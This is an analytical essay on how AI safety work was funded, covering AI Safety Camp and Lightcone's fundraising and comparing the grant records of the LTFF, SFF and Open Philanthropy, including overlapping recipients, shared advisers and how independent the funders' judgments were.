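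In another exchange, the estimated value of a new researcher depended heavily on the assumptions. Holton first assumed that each one costs $30,000 and does the equivalent of ten years of research, which gives 333 years of research per $1 million. A reader objected that this was far too optimistic. Holton then discounted later years at 20 per cent and counted only half of the new entrants as scientists, which reduced the estimate to about 75 years. If newcomers also need three years to become productive, it falls to about 37.

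The value of training a new researcher also depends on who pays their salary afterwards. If a university or company does, the camp's donors get the later research for nothing. If the same small group of charitable funders has to pay, the newcomer competes with people already in the field and displaces a project that would only just have been funded. The gain is then the difference in value between the newcomer's work and that project, which may be small. Arb leaned towards thinking that new researchers were worth more than extra money for established ones, but thought this depended on whether the field was shorter of people or money.

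### Fundraising since 2024

By 2024 the camp was at risk of closing, and its organisers published an appeal titled *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. A participant from 2021–22 replied that the camp was incredibly cheap and filled a gap that other programmes left. In April the organisers announced a tenth camp.

In the comments on *Funding Case AI Safety Camp*, an organiser confirmed that they had raised barely enough for a budget version of the tenth camp and would need more money for an eleventh. The organisers had received no income for running the ninth, which had 150 participants. By Arb's range of costs, a camp of that size would normally cost $90,000 to $450,000, so their unpaid work was a major donation. The camp could continue without paying them because it has few fixed costs and can shrink or skip a year, but a funder who sees it survive without paid staff may conclude that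 it does not need any.

Lightcone could not shrink so easily. It had full-time staff, an archive that other people's work depended on, and a mortgage that cost $1 million a year in interest. It also lost its largest funder. Good Ventures decided to stop funding this area of work, so Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep supporting Lightcone. Lightcone attributes the loss to the political and reputational concerns of Open Philanthropy's donors. Rose still thought a donation to Lightcone could reasonably be among the best options for people who shared its aims.

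SFF continued to fund Lightcone, but with less money than its recommenders' opinions might suggest. Lightcone says that about half of them usually have to recuse themselves from decisions about it because they are friends of its staff. The collapse of FTX reduced SFF's support further. Tallinn and SFC, the company behind the S-process software, provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. In return, Tallinn planned to pay only half of the next $2.58 million in grants that SFF recommended for Lightcone, withholding $1.29 million in total.

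Individual donors had to make up the difference. Lightcone sought $3 million in its appeal at the end of 2024 and raised just over $2 million. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 let it make a postponed interest payment. Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million that year against costs of $3.6 million, and LessWrong and the other projects used about $1.7 million in donations. The venue nearly supported itself, but MATS, which had supplied about $1.2 million of its revenue, was moving to its own building.

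For 2026, Lightcone asked for $2 million to continue as before and said it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. SFF offered to add 12.5 per cent to the first $2.6 million of donations, or at most $325,000. The rate would have been 25 per cent without the arrangement over the FTX settlement. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations, $57,155 above the $1.4 million threshold.

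Mikhail Samin urged people not to donate to Lightcone, arguing that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends and that some earlier donors regretted their gifts. Another commenter suggested halving salaries while the organisation was in danger. Habryka's policy was to pay staff about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry, but pay had fallen below that because he had not raised salaries for some time.

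Lightcone's newest service, Lightcone Commons, may be easier to fund because it charges for its grantmaking work. In its 2025 appeal, Lightcone said a shortage of money for itself was the biggest obstacle to its work on grantmaking software, and Habryka had not felt comfortable applying for a grant from a programme he helped run. By late 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants, according to its *The commons without the tragedy*. Its share of a $20 million round would equal almost a third of the $2 million Lightcone sought for the year, before costs and waived fees.

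## How the small funders' choices differed from Open Philanthropy's

SFF continued to fund Lightcone after Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, had stopped. Cases like this support the view that small funders sustained work that the largest funder would not pay for. But grant records for 2017 to 2021 show that the small funders also gave a lot of money to organisations Open Philanthropy was already funding.

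### Comparing the records

The LTFF figures below come from EA Funds' list of 94 grants between March 2017 and November 2020. The SFF figures cover 86 awards from four rounds (late 2019, late 2020 and the two rounds of 2021) and omit SFF's other two early rounds, worth about $2.7 million. Payments from several donors to the same recipient in one round count as one award. Open Philanthropy's total, median and average come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and cover its AI safety grants in all years up to 2024, so they describe a longer period and a narrower subject.

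| | LTFF | SFF | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $4.2 million | $25.0 million | About $336 million |
| Median grant | $30,000 | $142,500 | $257,000 |
| Average grant | $45,000 | $290,000 | $1.67 million |
| Largest grant, 2017–2021 | $488,994 (MIRI) | $1,417,000 (the LTFF) | $55 million (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |
| Typical recipient | An individual | A charity or university group | An institution |

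About two-thirds of the LTFF's grants went to named people, who received 47 per cent of the money. Their share of the money rises to 60 per cent without the five grants that Nick Beckstead made when he ran the fund alone. Only four of SFF's 86 awards were for named researchers or their groups, and a charity or university received the money in each case.

The averages differ more than the medians because Open Philanthropy made some very large grants. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $9.42 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. SFF divided $9.6 million among 17 recipients in the second half of that year.

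These records cannot show whom each funder turned down. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists only grants that EA Funds recommended, 1,591 of them from 2017 to 2025. For late 2021, Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF accepted 54 per cent of applications, excluding those it rejected at first glance, but they did not name the other applicants. An organisation missing from Open Philanthropy's records may have been refused, may never have applied, or may have received Open Philanthropy's money through BERI or the LTFF.

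Some successful grants are missing too. Until 2021, any SFF recommender could keep a grant off the published list, and the LTFF passed some requests to private donors. EA Funds' list also includes only eight of the 12 grants reported for one 2020 round.

Open Philanthropy's grant categories also make the comparison harder. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found 107 grants under the AI heading on Open Philanthropy's website but only three in the downloadable file. Open Philanthropy also classified its grants to CFAR and LessWrong as effective altruism rather than AI, so a comparison limited to its AI grants would make the small funders look more distinctive than they were.

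### The organisations they shared

The table shows seven recipients that both Open Philanthropy and at least one of the small funds supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) records the fund's support for MIRI, and *An Overview* records Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to CHAI.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy | LTFF | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
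| MIRI | $3.75 million in 2017, $6.2 million in 2020 | $679,000 | $543,000 |
| CFAR | $1.56 million in January 2018, partly for the summer programme SPARC | $324,000 | $1,661,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Grants in 2018, 2019 and 2020 | $191,000 | $110,000 |
| Ought | Grants from 2018 | $60,000 | $792,000 |
| CHAI at Berkeley, including Andrew Critch's work there | $5.56 million in 2016, about $11 million in 2021 | $75,000 | $2,175,000 |
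| Future of Humanity Institute and Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there | Grants in 2017, 2018 and 2020 | – | $1,351,000 |
| AI Impacts | Grants in 2016 and 2018 | $75,000 | $403,000 |

All of Beckstead's LTFF money went to organisations that Open Philanthropy also supported. After he left, the groups in the table received $650,000 from the LTFF, or 20 per cent of what it granted up to November 2020. The same groups received 28 per cent of SFF's money. That share rises to 38 per cent if we include LessWrong and Lightcone, the Future of Life Institute and SFF's general support for BERI.

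These shares are minimums, because Open Philanthropy also supported some of the other recipients. One was the Center for Election Science, which promotes a different way of counting votes and seems an odd choice for funds concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy had already given it more than $2 million before the LTFF gave it $50,000 in 2020 and SFF gave it $44,000.

By these figures, the LTFF's portfolio differed clearly from Open Philanthropy's once the committee took over. SFF's was closer to Open Philanthropy's but covered a wider range of subjects.

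### Recipients missing from Open Philanthropy's list

Policy work allows a more careful check. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists every grant up to 2020 that it made at least partly to influence how governments, companies and others govern AI. Six organisations that work on AI policy or on catastrophic risks more broadly received money from SFF in late 2019 or late 2020 but do not appear on that list:

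- **Median Group**, a small research group, received $268,000.
- **The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute**, which studies several kinds of catastrophe, received $239,000.
- **Modeling Cooperation**, which builds models of competition between AI developers, received $124,000.
- **The Future Society**, an AI policy charity, received $87,000.
- **The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations**, in the British Parliament, received $80,000, and another $62,000 from the LTFF.
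- **The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk**, at Cambridge, received $70,000.

Open Philanthropy could still have funded any of these six for another reason, such as work on pandemics. The six received $868,000 in total, or 15 per cent of the money in those two rounds.

Open Philanthropy also supported many organisations that the small funds did not. Of its 32 grants from 2017 to 2020, 11 went to American policy and security organisations such as RAND, the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. None of these organisations appears in the LTFF's list or in the two SFF rounds. Open Philanthropy tried to give governments better advice on AI, mainly through institutions that officials already knew. SFF and the LTFF funded smaller groups, several of them in Britain.

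Other recipients were outside Open Philanthropy's programmes on AI and existential risk. In late 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $430,000, or 21 per cent of that round, for longevity research, meditation and the legal rights of nature. These grants reflect a wider idea of what helps humanity flourish, so they are weak evidence of how the funders would have judged the same AI safety project.

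ALLFED is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy took emergency food seriously enough to fund research on it at Pennsylvania State University in 2020, but it was SFF that gave ALLFED more than $1 million. The two funders apparently disagreed about who should do the research.

### Size and legal form

The LTFF's grants to individuals are the clearest difference, but Open Philanthropy also funded individuals, through a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $2,325,000 for the 2019 class, $2,300,000 for 2020 and $1,000,000 for 2021. Together, those three classes cost more than all the LTFF's grants up to November 2020.

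Fellowships suit a large funder because it can choose a whole class through one competition, and each student already has a university and a supervisor. They did not suit someone who wanted six months' pay to leave a job and study alone. Open Philanthropy made more grants of that kind after 2021. In 2022 it paid for career changes and gave Jérémy Scheurer $110,000 for independent research on AI alignment. Open Philanthropy's *AI funding for individuals work and study support* records another $113,372 for individuals.

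*Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until* announced in 2019 that SFF applicants needed charity status or a sponsor. This rule helps explain why SFF's grant list resembles Open Philanthropy's more than the LTFF's does.

Size and legal form therefore explain much of what made the LTFF distinctive. Open Philanthropy might have wanted to fund many of the same people if processing their applications had taken no time or money.

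### Small grants before large ones

A small funder can also support a project before a large funder is ready to. The LTFF gave BERI $14,838 in March 2017, four months before Open Philanthropy gave it 27 times as much. The LTFF grant plausibly mattered, since BERI had little other money to hire its first staff. But Beckstead, who made the grant, worked at Open Philanthropy, so the LTFF usefully let an Open Philanthropy employee act sooner without adding an independent judgment of BERI.

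The LTFF paid for Dan Hendrycks's benchmark of moral judgement in spring 2020. Open Philanthropy also chose him for the 2020 class of its fellowship, and in November 2022 it gave $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety, which he had co-founded. Its staff already knew and supported him by then, so the order of the two grants does not show that the LTFF spotted him first. The LTFF's money probably helped to produce the benchmark but is unlikely to have made the later grant possible.

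The first grant may have mattered more for AI Safety Support, a charity that helped newcomers to the field. It received $200,000 through SFF in the first half of 2021, to use for any purpose. Open Philanthropy gave it $42,000 in April 2022 and $1,538,000 that November. The larger sum was for the mentoring programme MATS, so Open Philanthropy was not endorsing everything SFF had supported. Still, SFF's money helped keep the charity running, which meant it could later receive grants on behalf of others.

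Sometimes Open Philanthropy backed an organisation early and the small funders later helped to sustain it. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR more than $1 million in 2016 and again in 2018, and SFF made its largest grant to CFAR in 2021. Open Philanthropy also funded AI Impacts before the LTFF or SFF did.

Several funders could also back the same project at about the same time. The LTFF and SFF both supported David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge in the first half of 2021, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a grant for machine-learning research at Cambridge that April, apparently also for Krueger.

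### Disagreement about what helps

Size and timing don't explain all the differences, because the funders also disagreed about what was worth funding. One example is agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would learn, decide and pursue goals. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a later forum post, cites most of this work as an example of what Open Philanthropy considered too weak to fund, and adds that Open Philanthropy could be wrong. The LTFF was more willing to support theory. In 2020 it gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, and the "deconfusion" grants of 2019 were similar in spirit.

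Open Philanthropy still gave almost $10 million in 2017 and 2020 to MIRI, the best-known centre for this kind of theory. The small funders differed by backing more of the individual theorists.

Policy grants raise a different disagreement, because success itself might do harm. Stricter rules in America and Europe might reduce the danger from AI, or they might move development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy calls this "sign uncertainty", since nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative. Its paper on AI governance gives an example with a grant of $1 million:

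| | Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant might fail | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| The grant might also do harm | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, yet it is only half as good a use of money as the first. A funder that wants at least 25 units for its $1 million should accept the grant only if the chance of harm is below 15 per cent. An evaluator who puts that chance at 10 per cent will therefore accept a grant that another, who puts it at 20 per cent, will reject.

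Two funders can therefore share the same goals, study the same proposal carefully and still disagree. Nobody can measure a difference of ten percentage points in a guess like this. If several funders make their own guesses, the field at least doesn't depend entirely on one guess.

### Shared people and shared money

That benefit depends on the guesses being independent, but the same people often helped make them. Beckstead ran the LTFF while he worked at Open Philanthropy, and Asya Bergal later chaired it while she worked there. Helen Toner, a member of the LTFF's first committee, had worked at Open Philanthropy and soon joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had just helped launch.

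The LTFF and SFF were even closer. Oliver Habryka was an LTFF manager and a named recommender in all four SFF rounds examined here. Alex Zhu held both roles in late 2019. That quarter the two funds had three recipients in common:

| Recipient | LTFF | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | $62,000 | $80,000 |
| Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress | $25,000 | $20,000 |

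These were three of the 15 recipients in the LTFF's November round. The two funds may have reached the same conclusion separately, or Habryka and Zhu may have passed information between them. An outsider who saw both grants could take them for two independent endorsements.

The funders also paid one another, as the main transfers show:

| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Open Philanthropy | A discretionary fund at CEA, run by Carl Shulman | $5,000,000 |
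| First half of 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | LTFF | $675,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | LTFF | $1,417,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | EA Funds, to make grants | $7,783,000 |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | EA Funds, for running costs | $573,000 |

The LTFF received $2,092,000 from the SFF's first two rounds of 2021, slightly more than the $2,081,577 that Bergal and her colleagues reported paying out in late 2021. Adding the two funds' totals for that year counts about $2.1 million twice.

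A fund can stay independent after taking money from another funder. Tallinn let the LTFF's managers choose the recipients, and when Open Philanthropy makes a grant for regranting, others make the individual decisions. But managers who expect to ask for more money next year may hesitate to make a grant that their main backer would dislike.

The influence of personal ties was also limited. Habryka was one of six recommenders, each with a separate budget, and some of the others, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, had quite different views. The evidence suggests that the funders were partly independent, so grants from three of them should count for less than three unrelated opinions.

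### Correcting errors and multiplying them

The table shows how much this matters in a simple model. Each funder has a 50 per cent chance of missing an excellent project and a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful one, and a project goes ahead if at least one funder approves it. In the third row, three funders follow the same advice half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Funders | Excellent project gets nothing | Harmful project gets money |
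|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 10% |
| Three, fully independent | 12.5% | 27% |
| Three, sharing advice half the time | 31% | 19% |
| Three, always sharing advice | 50% | 10% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Independent funders fund more good projects that would otherwise be missed, but also more bad ones, and both effects are smaller when the funders share advisers.

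Critics of the small funders therefore cannot fully maintain both of their main objections. If the same few people really advised everyone, a small fund was unlikely to back something that Open Philanthropy had rejected for good reason. The small funds must have judged more independently than the overlap in names suggests if they often acted alone.

The danger of a lenient funder also depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. A bad study grant wastes perhaps $30,000 and some of the recipient's time. A clumsy lobbying campaign or a careless publication about dangerous biology could harm people who had no part in the decision. In those cases, the next funder should take an earlier funder's refusal seriously as evidence.

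The LTFF was less lenient than its 54 per cent acceptance rate may suggest, because the rate leaves out the weakest applications and most of the fund's grants were of the cheaper and safer kind. The records contain no clear case of an LTFF or SFF grant that did serious harm after Open Philanthropy had turned the project down, but such a case would be hard to find because Open Philanthropy did not publish its refusals.

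A small funder can reduce the risk by asking why other funders said no. The answer might be that the budget was too small, that nobody had time to investigate, or that the plan was dangerous. Only the last reason should deter a second funder. Close ties to Open Philanthropy probably helped the LTFF's managers learn such reasons, though hearing a colleague's objection first makes it harder to judge a project independently. Managers could limit this by writing down their own assessment before they ask.

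*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in* estimates that by the mid-2020s, groups outside Good Ventures' remit could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. It suggests that these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get a grant in a recent SFF round. At the upper figure, a project twice as valuable as the weakest one Good Ventures would fund would get nothing. SFF's standard for these groups was higher than Open Philanthropy's because so many of them had nowhere else to apply.
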